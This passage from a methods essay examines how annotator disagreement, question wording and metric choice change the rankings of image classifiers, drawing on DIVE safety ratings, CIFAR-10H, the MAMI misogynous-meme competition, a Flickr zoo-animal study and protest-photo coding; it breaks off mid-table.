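Low agreement could also mean that people clicked at random. To check for this, the DIVE team added five obviously harmless pictures, such as a photograph of a dog, to each person's set and looked at who rated them harmful. Someone who always clicks "not harmful" passes this check, so the team also flagged anyone who clicked it more than 35 times. They also flagged people who finished in under 20 minutes, wrote fewer than two comments, or gave inconsistent answers. Reviewers then read each flagged person's answers and decided whether to keep them.

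Reading the answers matters because each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Some people find few pictures harmful. A third of the annotators in the final data wrote no comments, so the reviewers apparently didn't discard people for that alone. They did treat giving the same harm score for oneself and for others as a sign of low effort, which could count against people who think a picture is equally harmful to everyone. This risk may have been greater for Black annotators, whose two scores were closest on average.

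Random clicking lowers agreement within a group as much as agreement with outsiders, so it can't produce a ratio of the two well above 1. The ratio of 1.38 must therefore reflect some shared view. But this method can't distinguish a careless individual from one with unusual opinions. Showing people some pictures twice would help, but each DIVE annotator rated about 50 pictures, all different.

Some disagreement has neither cause. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) had professional annotators check 10,668 pairs of a picture and an everyday label, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse". Up to 33 people judged each pair, and 38.5% of the pairs had no two-thirds majority either way. For example, people disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Contestants had picked these pairs to fool classifiers, so the rate is far higher than normal. The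 researchers traced the disagreement to ambiguous pictures, the annotators' backgrounds and the wording of the task.

### Safety classifiers against the DIVE ratings

Rastogi and colleagues compared the DIVE ratings with those of LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and trained "policy raters", who had applied written safety rules to the same pictures. LlavaGuard flagged 34% of the pictures, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 25% and the policy raters flagged 24%. All three passed 51% of the pictures and flagged 9%, and they disagreed on the remaining 40%.

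The team compared each classifier's output with the most common DIVE score for each picture, and counted a miss when the classifier passed a picture that people had rated harmful. All three classifiers missed many of the pictures that DIVE's annotators found biased. ShieldGemma 2 also missed many violent ones.

The team calls these misses possible blind spots, but there are other explanations. The written rules may deliberately exclude some of what the annotators objected to. Also, the annotators saw the prompt, and a picture of scientists who are all men looks ordinary until one learns that the prompt asked for "typical scientists". If the classifiers saw only the picture, as image classifiers normally do, they could not detect this kind of bias.

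The comparison can't rank the classifiers either, because it leaves out false alarms. It still treats the most common score as the single correct answer for each picture.

The team also prompted a small vision-language model to imitate the different groups. When the prompt named a group, the rank correlation between the model's scores and that group's scores rose from 0.02 to 0.23. But that prompt also explained that 0 means safe and 4 very unsafe, which the prompt without a group did not, so the improvement may have little to do with the groups.

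### Scoring against the full spread of votes

Evaluators can avoid choosing one correct answer by comparing the classifier's probabilities with the share of votes for each answer. The usual measure is cross-entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_{\text{votes}}(c)\,\log p_{\text{model}}(c)$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Lower is better. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose.

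Suppose six of ten people rate a picture "unsafe" and four rate it "safe". Model A gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, model B gives it 0.95 and model C gives it 0.45.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Matches the majority label | yes | yes | no |
| Cross-entropy with the majority label | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy with the votes | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

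With a threshold of 0.5, A and B score the same against the majority label. Cross-entropy with the votes is much better for A (−0.6 ln 0.60 − 0.4 ln 0.40 = 0.67) than for B, which gives only 5% to an answer that four people in ten chose. Model C is almost as good as A on this metric, although it is wrong according to the majority label. The change comes from the labels as well as the metric, since cross-entropy with the majority label ranks B first (third row).

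Model A's cross-entropy of 0.67 is the lowest possible for this picture, because its prediction matches the votes exactly. When annotators disagree about a picture, even the best prediction has a cross-entropy above zero, so cross-entropies are comparable only between models tested on the same pictures.

This kind of scoring needs many votes. If 60% of people would call a picture unsafe, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and the share in a sample of three has one of 28. A single careless vote can also distort the scores. If nine people correctly call a landscape safe and one clicks "unsafe" by accident, a model that is 99.9% sure the landscape is safe scores 0.69, which is worse than the 0.33 for a model that is only 90% sure.

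### CIFAR-10H

An early large study of this kind, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), used pictures of objects. The team collected new labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. They asked 2,571 crowd workers to sort 200 images each into these classes. About one trial in twenty showed an obvious image, and the team dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, form the dataset CIFAR-10H.

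People disagreed on the CIFAR-10 images mainly because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and a blurry deer can look like a horse. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly for this reason. The disagreement therefore reflects what people can see and has little to do with their values.

The team trained eight types of neural network on the vote shares and, for comparison, on ordinary single labels. Training on the vote shares improved accuracy for every type and on every test set. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar pictures, where, for example, a zebra counted as a horse.

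The paper also gives the cross-entropy of networks trained in the ordinary way, against both kinds of label. Here are four of the eight.

| Network | Against single labels | Rank | Against votes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.15 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |
| ResNet, "preact" version | 0.20 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| ResNet | 0.25 | 3 | 0.82 | 4 |
| VGG | 0.26 | 4 | 0.71 | 2 |

VGG moves from last to second, although the metric is the same in both columns. The likely reason is overconfidence. A network that is nearly certain of every answer scores well against single labels if it is usually right, but badly against split votes. Further training on the votes cut VGG's score against them to 0.34 and DenseNet's to 0.32, narrowing the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.02. The vote-based ranking therefore probably reflects how each network had learned to express certainty more than how well it recognizes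 images.

### Other comparisons of rankings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, tested models that predict how each annotator will answer. In one dataset, ten people rated street photographs for qualities such as how safe the street looks. On the safety ratings, MaDL had the lowest accuracy of the four models, 0.46, and QuMAB had the highest, 0.58.

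Their second measure checks whether a model reproduces who agrees with whom. It computes kappa for every pair of annotators, once from their real ratings and once from the predicted ones, and compares the two sets. QuMAB came first again, with a difference of 0.24 (lower is better), but MaDL rose to second with 0.29. The change is small, and it didn't occur on the study's other dataset, videos of people showing emotions.

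EXIST, an annual contest in detecting sexism online, ranks its entries in two ways. In the 2024 edition, six people judged each meme, one from each combination of two genders and three age bands (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of EXIST 2024*). The "hard" ranking scores yes/no answers against the majority label and drops memes with a three-to-three split. The "soft" ranking scores probabilities against the votes and keeps those memes. For spotting sexist memes, one team, PINK, came 10th in the soft ranking and 20th in the hard one. For judging the author's intention, another team came 2nd in the hard ranking and 10th in the soft, while a third team came 4th in both.

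These shifts are hard to interpret because the two rankings contain different entries, so a team can rise ten places just because it has fewer rivals. Of the contest's 412 entries, 238 gave only yes/no or category answers and 174 gave probabilities.

Predicting the votes on memes is also difficult. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 for annotators' agreement on whether a meme in the 2025 edition is sexist, and 0.10 for one of the finer categories. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a system in the 2026 contest that predicts the spread of votes on a meme's intention. The system scored 0.323, while a baseline that gave every meme the same overall distribution scored 0.284.

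The evidence that vote-based labels change how classifiers rank is clearest for blurry pictures of animals and vehicles. It is much weaker for offensive pictures, where the objection to majority labels is strongest.

### The case for a single label

Where a written policy applies, the public's votes may be the wrong standard. If a platform bans nudity, a nude is a violation no matter how many annotators don't mind it, and users can reasonably expect the same rule for everyone. Wang and colleagues agree that evaluation against a policy serves essential purposes, and they offer annotators' comments and disagreements as a supplement. Raters who apply a policy still disagree, though. On the DIVE pictures, an average of 4.1 out of five policy raters gave the same answer, so about one in five dissented despite their training.

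A moderator has to leave a picture up or take it down, but doesn't need a yes/no label to decide. Suppose a platform considers it three times as bad to show someone a picture they find harmful as to withhold one they would find harmless. It should then remove any picture that more than a quarter of viewers would find harmful, including one that four out of ten raters called unsafe. A majority label fixes the cut-off at one half, however bad the platform considers each mistake. The spread of votes lets the platform choose its own cut-off and send divided cases to human reviewers.

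The most practical argument for a single label is the price. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgments, or about 38 cents per image for 51 votes. Rating harm takes longer, and the DIVE team paid $22.50 for about 50 ratings, or roughly $14 per picture. At that rate, rating a test set the size of UnsafeBench would cost over $140,000, compared with about $14,000 for three votes per picture.

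## Misogynous memes: one competition, two rankings

Evaluators have to decide how detailed a question to ask, as well as whether to keep every vote or only a majority label. A platform may need to know only whether a picture breaks its rules, or also which rule it breaks. In a 2022 competition, teams answered both kinds of question about the same 1,000 memes (pictures with text laid over them), and the organizers published a separate ranking for each.

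The Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification (MAMI) competition was part of SemEval, an annual series of contests in language technology. Its organisers, Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), report in *SemEval-2022 Task 5* that 65 teams took part in the first task, which was to decide whether each meme was misogynous. In the second task, 41 teams had to identify the types of misogyny in each meme: shaming, stereotype, objectification or violence. A meme can show several types, or none if it is not misogynous.

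### How the memes got their labels

The organisers collected 15,000 memes from Twitter, Reddit and meme sites such as 9GAG and Imgur. They looked in threads about women, in anti-feminist forums, in discussions of famous women such as Michelle Obama, and under hashtags such as #girlfriend and #feminist. The final training set has 10,000 memes and the test set 1,000, and the organisers chose them so that exactly half of each is misogynous. The share would be far lower in a normal feed, which would also lower F1 for the misogynous class.

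Three crowd workers judged each meme, and the label is the answer that at least two of them gave. Fleiss' kappa for the yes/no label is 0.5767. With yes and no answers balanced, this means that any given pair of workers agreed on about 79% of the memes on average. If their mistakes were independent, each worker would be right 88% of the time and the majority 96%.

For the types, kappa is only 0.3373. Ordinary kappa treats two answers as either the same or different, which is too strict when each answer is a set of ticked boxes. The organisers therefore used MASI, which measures how much two sets overlap. It divides the number of types that both workers ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked, then reduces the result unless the two sets are identical. If one worker ticks "stereotype" and another ticks both "stereotype" and "objectification", the overlap is 1/2, which MASI reduces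 to 1/3. Ordinary kappa would count it as 0.

Annotators often agreed that a meme was misogynous but disagreed about the type of misogyny. Muti, Korre and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *UniBO at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, counted 248 misogynous training memes with no type label, presumably because no type got two votes.

### The two leaderboards

The competition ranked teams by macro F1 on whether a meme was misogynous and by weighted F1 on the types of misogyny. Forty teams appear on both lists. The table shows some of them, ranked by score.

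| Team | Yes/no, macro F1 | Rank | Types, weighted F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCB | 0.834 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 (tied) |
| DD-TIG | 0.794 | 2 | 0.728 | 5 |
| RIT Boston | 0.778 | 3 | 0.689 | 19 |
| Poirot | 0.759 | 6 | 0.632 | 34 |
| RubCSG | 0.755 | 8 (tied) | 0.709 | 9 |
| TIB-VA | 0.734 | 13 | 0.731 | 1 (tied) |
| codec | 0.715 | 20 | 0.698 | 13 |
| QMUL | 0.714 | 21 (tied) | 0.713 | 7 |

SRCB, a Samsung team from Beijing, leads both rankings. TIB-VA rises from 13th on the yes/no question to a tie for first on types, while RIT Boston and Poirot fall a long way. The rank correlation across the 40 teams is 0.70, and six of the top ten on the yes/no question are also in the top ten on types.

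Ranks exaggerate some of these moves because the type scores are close together. The top 19 teams on types are within 0.042 of each other, so RIT Boston dropped 16 places over a score gap slightly smaller than its lead over TIB-VA on the yes/no question. Poirot, however, is 0.10 behind the leaders on types, which is a large gap.

### How a better detector can be a worse sorter

The ranking can reverse even when the classifiers, images and labels stay the same. In a small example, a test set has 60 safe, 20 nude and 20 violent images. Classifier A flags every unsafe image but gets the type wrong half the time. Classifier B gets the type right on every image it flags but misses four images in each unsafe class.

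| True class | Answers of A | Answers of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 safe | 60 safe | 60 safe |
| 20 nude | 10 nude, 10 violent | 16 nude, 4 safe |
| 20 violent | 10 violent, 10 nude | 16 violent, 4 safe |

In classifying images as safe or unsafe, A makes no mistakes and B makes eight. In classifying them into the three classes, A makes 20 mistakes and B still makes eight.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safe or unsafe | 1.00 | 0.92 |
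| Macro F1, safe or unsafe | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy, three classes | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Macro F1, three classes | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Merging classes can never lower accuracy. If a classifier's answer matches the label before the merger, both end up in the same merged class, so the answer is still right. Some wrong answers become right, namely those that confused two of the merged classes. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{merged}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{detailed}} + w$$

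where w is the share of images on which the classifier confused classes that the merger joins. For A, w is 0.20, and for B it is 0. A overtakes B because its extra gain of 0.20 is larger than the 0.12 by which it trailed.

The guarantee doesn't extend to macro F1. Suppose there are 10 safe, 45 nude and 45 violent images, and a classifier's only mistakes are five safe images labeled nude. Its F1 is 0.67 for safe, 0.95 for nude and 1.00 for violent, an average of 0.87. If nude and violent are merged into one class, F1 is 0.67 for safe and 0.97 for the merged class. The average falls to 0.82 because the safe class now counts for half of it instead of a third.

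### Whether each team entered one system

MAMI is a less clean comparison than this example because teams could enter different systems for the two tasks, and their published papers show that some did.

RIT Boston, a team from the Rakuten Institute of Technology, concentrated on the yes/no question of whether a meme is misogynous. Chen and Chou (2022), in *RIT Boston at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, used CLIP to turn each meme's picture and text into numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. They describe no system for identifying the types of misogyny, so the team's 19th place in that ranking may mostly reflect its focus on the yes/no question.

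Chen and Chou also labelled 250 of the 1,000 test memes themselves, after studying the training labels to learn how, and added them to their training data. Macro F1 rose from 0.765 to 0.777, and one further step brought it to the final 0.778. Training on these memes breaks the rule against using test images, although the team used its own labels and not the official ones. The organisers mention the practice without objecting. Without the added memes, the score of 0.765 would have put the team fourth instead of third.

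Srivastava (2022) competed alone as Poirot, with one system for the yes/no question and another for the types. Both extracted features from the picture and the text in the same way, but the second added a network that models which types tend to occur together. *Poirot at SemEval-2022 Task 5* contains the best controlled comparison in the competition. Srivastava combined each of two image networks, one trained on ImageNet and one trained further on pornographic and similar pictures, with the text in nine different proportions. The network trained on explicit pictures did better on the yes/no question in eight of the nine settings, and the ImageNet network did better on the types in seven of the nine.

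Srivastava suggests that explicit pictures help a classifier detect that something is wrong with a meme, while distinguishing the types requires more general features. Classifiers A and B would fit that pattern. But the differences on types are at most 0.011, and the ImageNet network is also the deeper of the two. His best score on types, 0.645, would have moved Poirot only from 34th to 27th.

SRCB used one scheme throughout, with a separate classifier for each type. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SRCB at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, then used the yes/no answers and the type answers to correct each other. If the yes/no classifier was confident that a meme was harmless, they deleted any types assigned to it. If the yes/no classifier was unsure and the meme had several types, they changed the yes/no answer to "misogynous". These corrections raised the yes/no score from 0.819 to 0.834 and the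 type score from 0.719 to 0.731. Without them, SRCB would still have won the yes/no task but would have come sixth on types.

Muti and colleagues tried a one-way version of the same idea, deleting all the types of any meme that their yes/no model classified as harmless. They trained one version of the yes/no model for five rounds and another for six. The six-round model had the better yes/no score, 0.727 against 0.703, but using it to delete types gave a type score of 0.588 instead of 0.710. They attribute the lower score to the model deleting more types, some of them correct. But it wrongly classified only 57 misogynous memes as harmless, which seems too few to cause a loss of 12 points, so there may have been an error in that run.

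Several other teams used one design for both tasks. Yu, Boenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *RubCSG at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, moved only from a tie for eighth to ninth. The Codec team (*Codec at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, 2022) went from 20th to 13th, and DD-TIG from second to fifth. Hakimov, Cheema and Ewerth (2022), in *TIB-VA at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, also describe a single architecture, yet their team moved 12 places. The two teams that fell furthest in the table did not use one system for both tasks, so the change of question alone probably had a smaller effect than the leaderboards suggest.

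### Which differences could be luck

With 1,000 test memes and about three quarters of the answers right, chance alone moves a score by 1.4 points in either direction. To avoid ranking teams on such differences, the organisers put teams in groups using McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same images. It ignores images that both got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only the first classifier got right and c the number that only the second got right, the test statistic is

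$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two classifiers are equally accurate, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It depends on how often the classifiers disagree as well as on the gap between them. With b = 90 and c = 60, the gap is 30 memes and the statistic is 6.0, so the difference is significant. With b = 150 and c = 120, the gap is still 30 memes, but the statistic is 3.3, so the difference could be luck.

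The organisers grouped the teams by going down the list from the top. A team joined the current group if its score was the same as that of the group's best team or not significantly different from it. Otherwise, it started a new group. On the yes/no question, SRCB is alone in the first group. DD-TIG, RIT Boston and NLPros form the second, and the third runs from ASRtrans in fifth place to TIB-VA in 13th.

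Poirot and TIB-VA are therefore in the same group on the yes/no question, and the data do not show that Poirot was better there. The evidence that RIT Boston beat TIB-VA on that question is stronger. Macro F1 is close to accuracy on a balanced test, so RIT Boston's lead of 0.044 is about 44 memes, which would be significant unless the two systems disagreed on about half of the test set. TIB-VA finished well ahead of RIT Boston on types, which makes this the most convincing reversal in the competition, though the likely reason is that RIT Boston cared more about one of the tasks.

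NLPros, with 0.771, is in the second group and ASRtrans, with 0.761, is in the third, but the procedure compared each of them only with DD-TIG. A group boundary between neighbours is therefore no evidence that one is better than the other.

For the ranking on types, the organisers ran four tests on each pair of teams, one for each type, and separated the two teams if any test found a significant difference. If the tests are independent, this separates two equally good systems about 19% of the time. The 42 entries on this list, including the organisers' own baselines, fall into 30 groups, whereas the 69 entries on the yes/no list fall into ten. QMUL and Unibo (the team of Muti and colleagues) have overall scores of 0.713 and 0.710 but are in different groups. This can happen because two systems can make quite different mistakes on one type and still be about equally good overall.

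Teams also cause confusion when they quote their group numbers as ranks. Muti and colleagues report fourth place on both tasks, but four is their group number. By score, they were tied for 14th on the yes/no question and eighth on types.

### One metric, several descriptions

The type score is hard to interpret because papers on the competition describe it differently. Fersini and colleagues describe the usual weighted F1 over the four types. Chen and Chou call the metric micro F1, which pools all the answers before calculating a single score. Srivastava counts "misogynous" as a fifth label in addition to the four types.

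The figures that Muti and colleagues published for their system let us check how the official score was calculated. Their F1 scores for the four types are 0.49 for shaming, 0.56 for stereotype, 0.67 for objectification and 0.58 for violence. The weighted average is 0.59, far below their official 0.710. But if we also calculate an F1 score for the memes without each type, and average the two scores for each type, the weighted average is 0.71. Adding "misogynous" as a fifth label also gives 0.71, so we can't tell from these figures whether the official score included it. The official score evidently gave credit for correctly leaving a type out, which the plain description does not suggest.

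The choice between these formulas can reverse a ranking. Here are the scores for Muti and colleagues' system and two useless ones, calculated with the four types and the test set's real label counts.

| | F1 for having the type | Average of F1 for having and not having it |
|---|---|---|
| Muti and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Every type on every meme | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| No type on any meme | 0.00 | 0.41 |

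A system that never assigns a type comes last under one formula, but under the other it beats a system that always assigns all four. The weakest of the organisers' baselines scored 0.421 on types, barely more than the 0.41 for never assigning one. The two formulas for macro F1 that Opitz and Burst compared can also rank systems differently.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the metric rewarded finding the rarer label, so they tuned their classifiers to assign types as often as possible. This was a sensible strategy, but it means part of SRCB's score reflects how well the team understood the metric.

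### Training memes and test memes

The organisers describe one procedure for collecting and labelling all the memes, yet the training and test sets differ a good deal. According to the counts in Muti and colleagues' paper, 39% of the training memes with a type have more than one, compared with 78% in the test set. A system that learned from the training set how many types to expect would assign too few types to the test memes. Of the memes that Muti and colleagues' system assigned any type, 26% were given only "stereotype". That is the same share as in the training set, but the true share among the misogynous test memes is 6%.

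Wang and colleagues found the same shift on the yes/no question. They held back part of the training set to compare three classifiers built on CLIP features, and later scored the same classifiers on the test set.

| Classifier uses | Macro F1, held-back training memes | Macro F1, test memes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90.1 | 65.4 |
| Picture only | 85.2 | 77.6 |
| Picture and text | 82.4 | 75.1 |

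The text classifier ranked first on the held-back training memes and last on the test set. Wang and colleagues found that the common words differ between the training and test sets, and they think the test set has many more ambiguous memes. Memes also reuse each other's captions, so the text classifier may have done well on the held-back memes by recognizing phrases from the rest of the training set. A team that chose its system by held-back scores would have picked the one that did worst on the test set. SRCB built its system on the picture classifier, which had the best test score.

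Most systems flagged too many memes. At least half of the teams misclassified 220 of the 500 harmless memes, but only 46 of the 500 misogynous ones. Among the 109 harmless memes that at least three quarters of the teams had flagged, the organisers found that 38% contained words such as "kitchen", "dishwasher" or "woman", and 31% showed close-ups of women. Some were feminist memes, and some repeated a sexist phrase to subvert it.

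Some of the mistakes in classifying types of misogyny may be faults in the labels. Many systems assigned "stereotype" to memes without that label, and the organisers concede that some of these memes could count as benevolent sexism, which praises women for keeping to traditional roles. They kept their annotators' labels because these reflect what most people think, so a classifier loses points for assigning "stereotype" to such memes.

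### Choosing a metric from the use

Every metric contains an assumption about how bad each mistake is. In the example with nude and violent images, three-class accuracy counts a wrong type as exactly as bad as a miss, and binary accuracy does not count it as a mistake at all. Few users would agree with either. Classifier A gives 20 images the wrong type and B misses eight, so A is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong type.

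The ratio depends on how the platform uses the classifier's output. If a platform deletes every unsafe picture, the type hardly matters, and the platform should score candidates on the yes/no question. If it puts nudity behind an age check and sends violence to a specialist team, a picture labelled with the wrong type gets the wrong treatment, and B may well be better.

A social scientist who wants to know how many nude and violent pictures a collection contains should prefer A, perhaps surprisingly. Its mistakes cancel out, because it calls ten violent images nude and ten nude images violent, and so it reports 20 of each, which is correct. B reports 16 of each. Someone with this purpose should compare the classifiers' totals with the true totals, since neither accuracy nor F1 measures this. (The errors would have to cancel on new images too, which nobody should assume without checking.)

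The weights in an average matter too. MAMI's type score gives 70% of its weight to stereotype and objectification, because they are the most common types, and 15% to violence. If Muti and colleagues' system had never assigned the violence type, its score would have dropped by less than five points and still have beaten 16 other teams. At least half of the teams missed 65 of the 153 violent memes. A platform that worries most about incitement to attack women would do better to set a minimum recall for violence and rank only the systems that reach it. That is the same kind of decision as the choice between Q16 and GPT-4V for hateful images.

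Researchers also choose which types of misogyny to label. Kanwar, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *What is Beneath Misogyny*, sort misogynous memes into four categories: Kitchen, Leadership, Working and Shopping. MAMI's guidelines would put most kitchen jokes under "stereotype", so a classifier could be good at one set of types and poor at the other. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026) avoids the problem by detecting only whether a meme is misogynous or sexist.

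Evaluators who don't know how others will use their results can publish the full table of answers against labels, so that readers can calculate whichever score fits their purpose. For classifiers A and B, this takes nine numbers each, and every score in this example can be calculated from them. MAMI's four overlapping types allow 16 possible answers for each meme, so the table would have 256 cells, which would still fit in an appendix.

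## Flickr animals and protest photographs: how the question is put

Evaluators must decide what to ask the classifier and the annotators before they choose a metric. Two research groups working with social-media photographs published enough detail to check how much the form of the question matters. One put the same question to the same model in two ways, and the other asked its annotators how certain they were.

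### Nine zoo animals on Flickr

Ecologists would like to use people's photographs as records of where animals live. Fox, Mengarelli and colleagues tested whether vision models could sort such photographs by species (*Computer Vision Models Offer Scalable Species Detection From Social Media Photographs*, 2025). They collected 13,230 Flickr pictures taken in US zoos whose title, description or tags named one of nine animals. The search for lions alone returned 6,150.

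One author recorded whether each picture showed the animal. A second author checked the labels and found nothing to correct. This check is weaker evidence than separate labels from two people, because people often confirm a label they are shown, as ImageNet's workers did.

By the team's counts, at least 5,134 of the pictures (39%) don't show the animal named in their text. Zoo visitors also photograph signs, buildings and each other, and some tag the wrong species. In other pictures, the animal is behind bars or glass, or appears with other species.

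The team tried three set-ups. In the first, CLIP chose between "lion is present" and "lion is not present". In the second, the same CLIP model chose from a list of 11 words: animal, plant, landscape, human, vehicle, building, object, food, drink, art and the animal's name. The third used BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to recognize over 450,000 species. It named the most likely species without a list from the researchers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

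| Animal | CLIP, yes/no | CLIP, list | BioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 52.8 | 96.4 | 79.7 |
| Flamingo | 35.1 | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| Gorilla | 55.2 | 93.6 | 56.2 |
| Koala | 53.3 | 87.7 | 81.1 |
| Lion | 42.7 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Orangutan | 64.0 | 96.6 | 61.4 |
| Ostrich | 67.5 | 87.3 | 75.9 |
| Penguin | 28.2 | 89.7 | 67.7 |
| Polar bear | 77.9 | 83.4 | 76.0 |
| Average | 53.0 | 91.1 | 74.7 |

The list scored higher than the yes/no prompt for every animal, by 38 points on average, with the same model and pictures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the authors chose the words on the list after noting what the mistagged pictures showed, and they did not adjust the yes/no prompt in this way. But this can't explain a gap of 38 points. At least 68% of the penguin pictures show a penguin, so a program that always answered "present" would have scored at least 68%, compared with the yes/no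 prompt's 28%.

### Why "is not present" fails

CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's, which only works if the candidate sentences have clearly different embeddings. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that CLIP hardly separates captions with a negation from captions without one. CLIP-like models often did much worse than chance on questions whose correct answer was a negated sentence.

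CLIP barely distinguishes "penguin is present" from "penguin is not present", so small accidental differences decide which one it chooses. With penguins, these differences mostly favoured "not present". The model missed 753 penguin pictures and wrongly reported penguins in 46 others. Reversing all its answers would have given an accuracy of 72%.

Difficulty with negation is a weakness of CLIP and its relatives, and yes/no questions can work with other models. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, write that CLIP typically still fails at negation, whereas models that answer in words are usually very good at simple yes/no questions about a picture. With CLIP, it is better to replace the negation with things a picture can show, such as "building" or "vehicle".

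### BioCLIP and the length of the list

BioCLIP had the fewest false positives, with 17 for lions and 8 for flamingos. Over all nine animals, the list prompt correctly identified 7,959 pictures and wrongly flagged 797 others, a precision of 0.91 and a recall of at least 0.98. BioCLIP correctly identified 5,289, or about two thirds. Fox and colleagues recommend the list prompt for overall accuracy and BioCLIP for building a database of sightings, where a false record may do more harm than a missed one.

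Part of BioCLIP's advantage probably comes from having hundreds of thousands of names to choose from. A photograph of a gift shop counts as a false alarm only if BioCLIP names exactly the animal in the tags. The long list also increases its misses, because naming a close relative of the gorilla counts as missing the gorilla. Fox and colleagues didn't try BioCLIP with the short list because BioCLIP has no answer for a building.

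BioCLIP does very well when given a list of species. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) gave it and four small vision-language models the same 96 candidate species. On clear photographs, BioCLIP got 89.7% right and the best of the others got 56.5%. The study didn't compare BioCLIP with CLIP, so it doesn't contradict the Flickr result, but it suggests that BioCLIP's 74.7% partly reflects the lack of a list.

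Without a list, between 5.9% and 9.6% of the small models' answers were names of species that don't exist. It is less clear whether the models scored better with or without the list, because for three of the four, the better format differed between the two samples of images.

Fox and colleagues also report average precision, which they say they calculated only on pictures that show the animal. That can't be right, because if every picture shows the animal, there can be no false positives, so precision is 1 at every threshold and any classifier gets a perfect score. The published values include 0.35 for lions with the yes/no prompt and 0.82 with the list, so the calculation must have included other pictures. I would give these figures little weight.

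### Two question formats, two rankings

In the animal study, the same prompt did better for every species. With other models, the question format can also change which model scores highest. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, asked four vision-language models about the same images in multiple-choice and true/false form. These are the percentages of correct answers on MTARSI, a set of aircraft pictures taken from above.

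| Model | Multiple choice | Rank | True/false | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 71.3 | 1 | 62.9 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70.1 | 2 | 65.1 | 3 |
| InternVL3 | 64.1 | 3 | 74.0 | 1 |
| LLaVA | 60.3 | 4 | 71.6 | 2 |

The rank correlation is −0.8. The two Qwen models were not far above chance on the true/false questions, where guessing gets half right. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL came first and LLaVA last in both formats, and the middle two models swapped places.

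Some changes to the question make little difference. In *GPT-4o for Visual Political Communication* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2025), GPT-4o sorted election campaign images into types, and arranging the prompt's categories in a hierarchy hardly affected the results.

### Protest photographs and Cohen's kappa

The form of the question also affects how well annotators seem to agree. Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, collected photographs that Twitter users had posted around large protests. Four coders labelled 141,538 of the photographs, which came from ten countries. A picture counted as a protest if it showed at least one person making a political statement in public, so a banner without a protester did not count.

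The images are only partly unfiltered. The team drew the first 6,000 images per country at random, but in later rounds it used a classifier to select more images likely to show protests. Protest images make up 11% of the final set.

The coders chose between four labels: no protest (certain), no protest (unsure), protest (unsure) and protest (certain). Two coders labelled 65,120 of the images, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. This has the same form as Fleiss' kappa, but chance agreement uses each coder's own habits instead of the pooled votes:

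$$P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of images to which the first and second coder gave label c. If one coder labels 30% of images as protests and the other 10%, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. Fleiss' version uses the average of the two shares, 20%, for both coders and gives 0.68.

Because the pair of coders varied from image to image, Scholz and colleagues also calculated an intraclass correlation, which treats the labels as points on a scale from 1 to 4. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between images. With two coders and many images,

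$$\text{ICC} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } d^2}{2 \times \text{variance of all scores}}$$

where d is the gap between the two coders' scores for an image.

### Why merging raises kappa and lowers the intraclass correlation

The team merged the four labels into "protest" and "no protest" to train its classifiers. Kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.81, while the intraclass correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.79. An example with 100 images and two equally strict coders gives the same pattern.

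| The two coders' labels | Images | d² with four labels | d² after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "no protest (certain)" | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Both "protest (certain)" | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Same side, one certain and one unsure | 12 (6 on each side) | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite sides, both unsure | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite sides, both certain | 4 | 9 | 1 |

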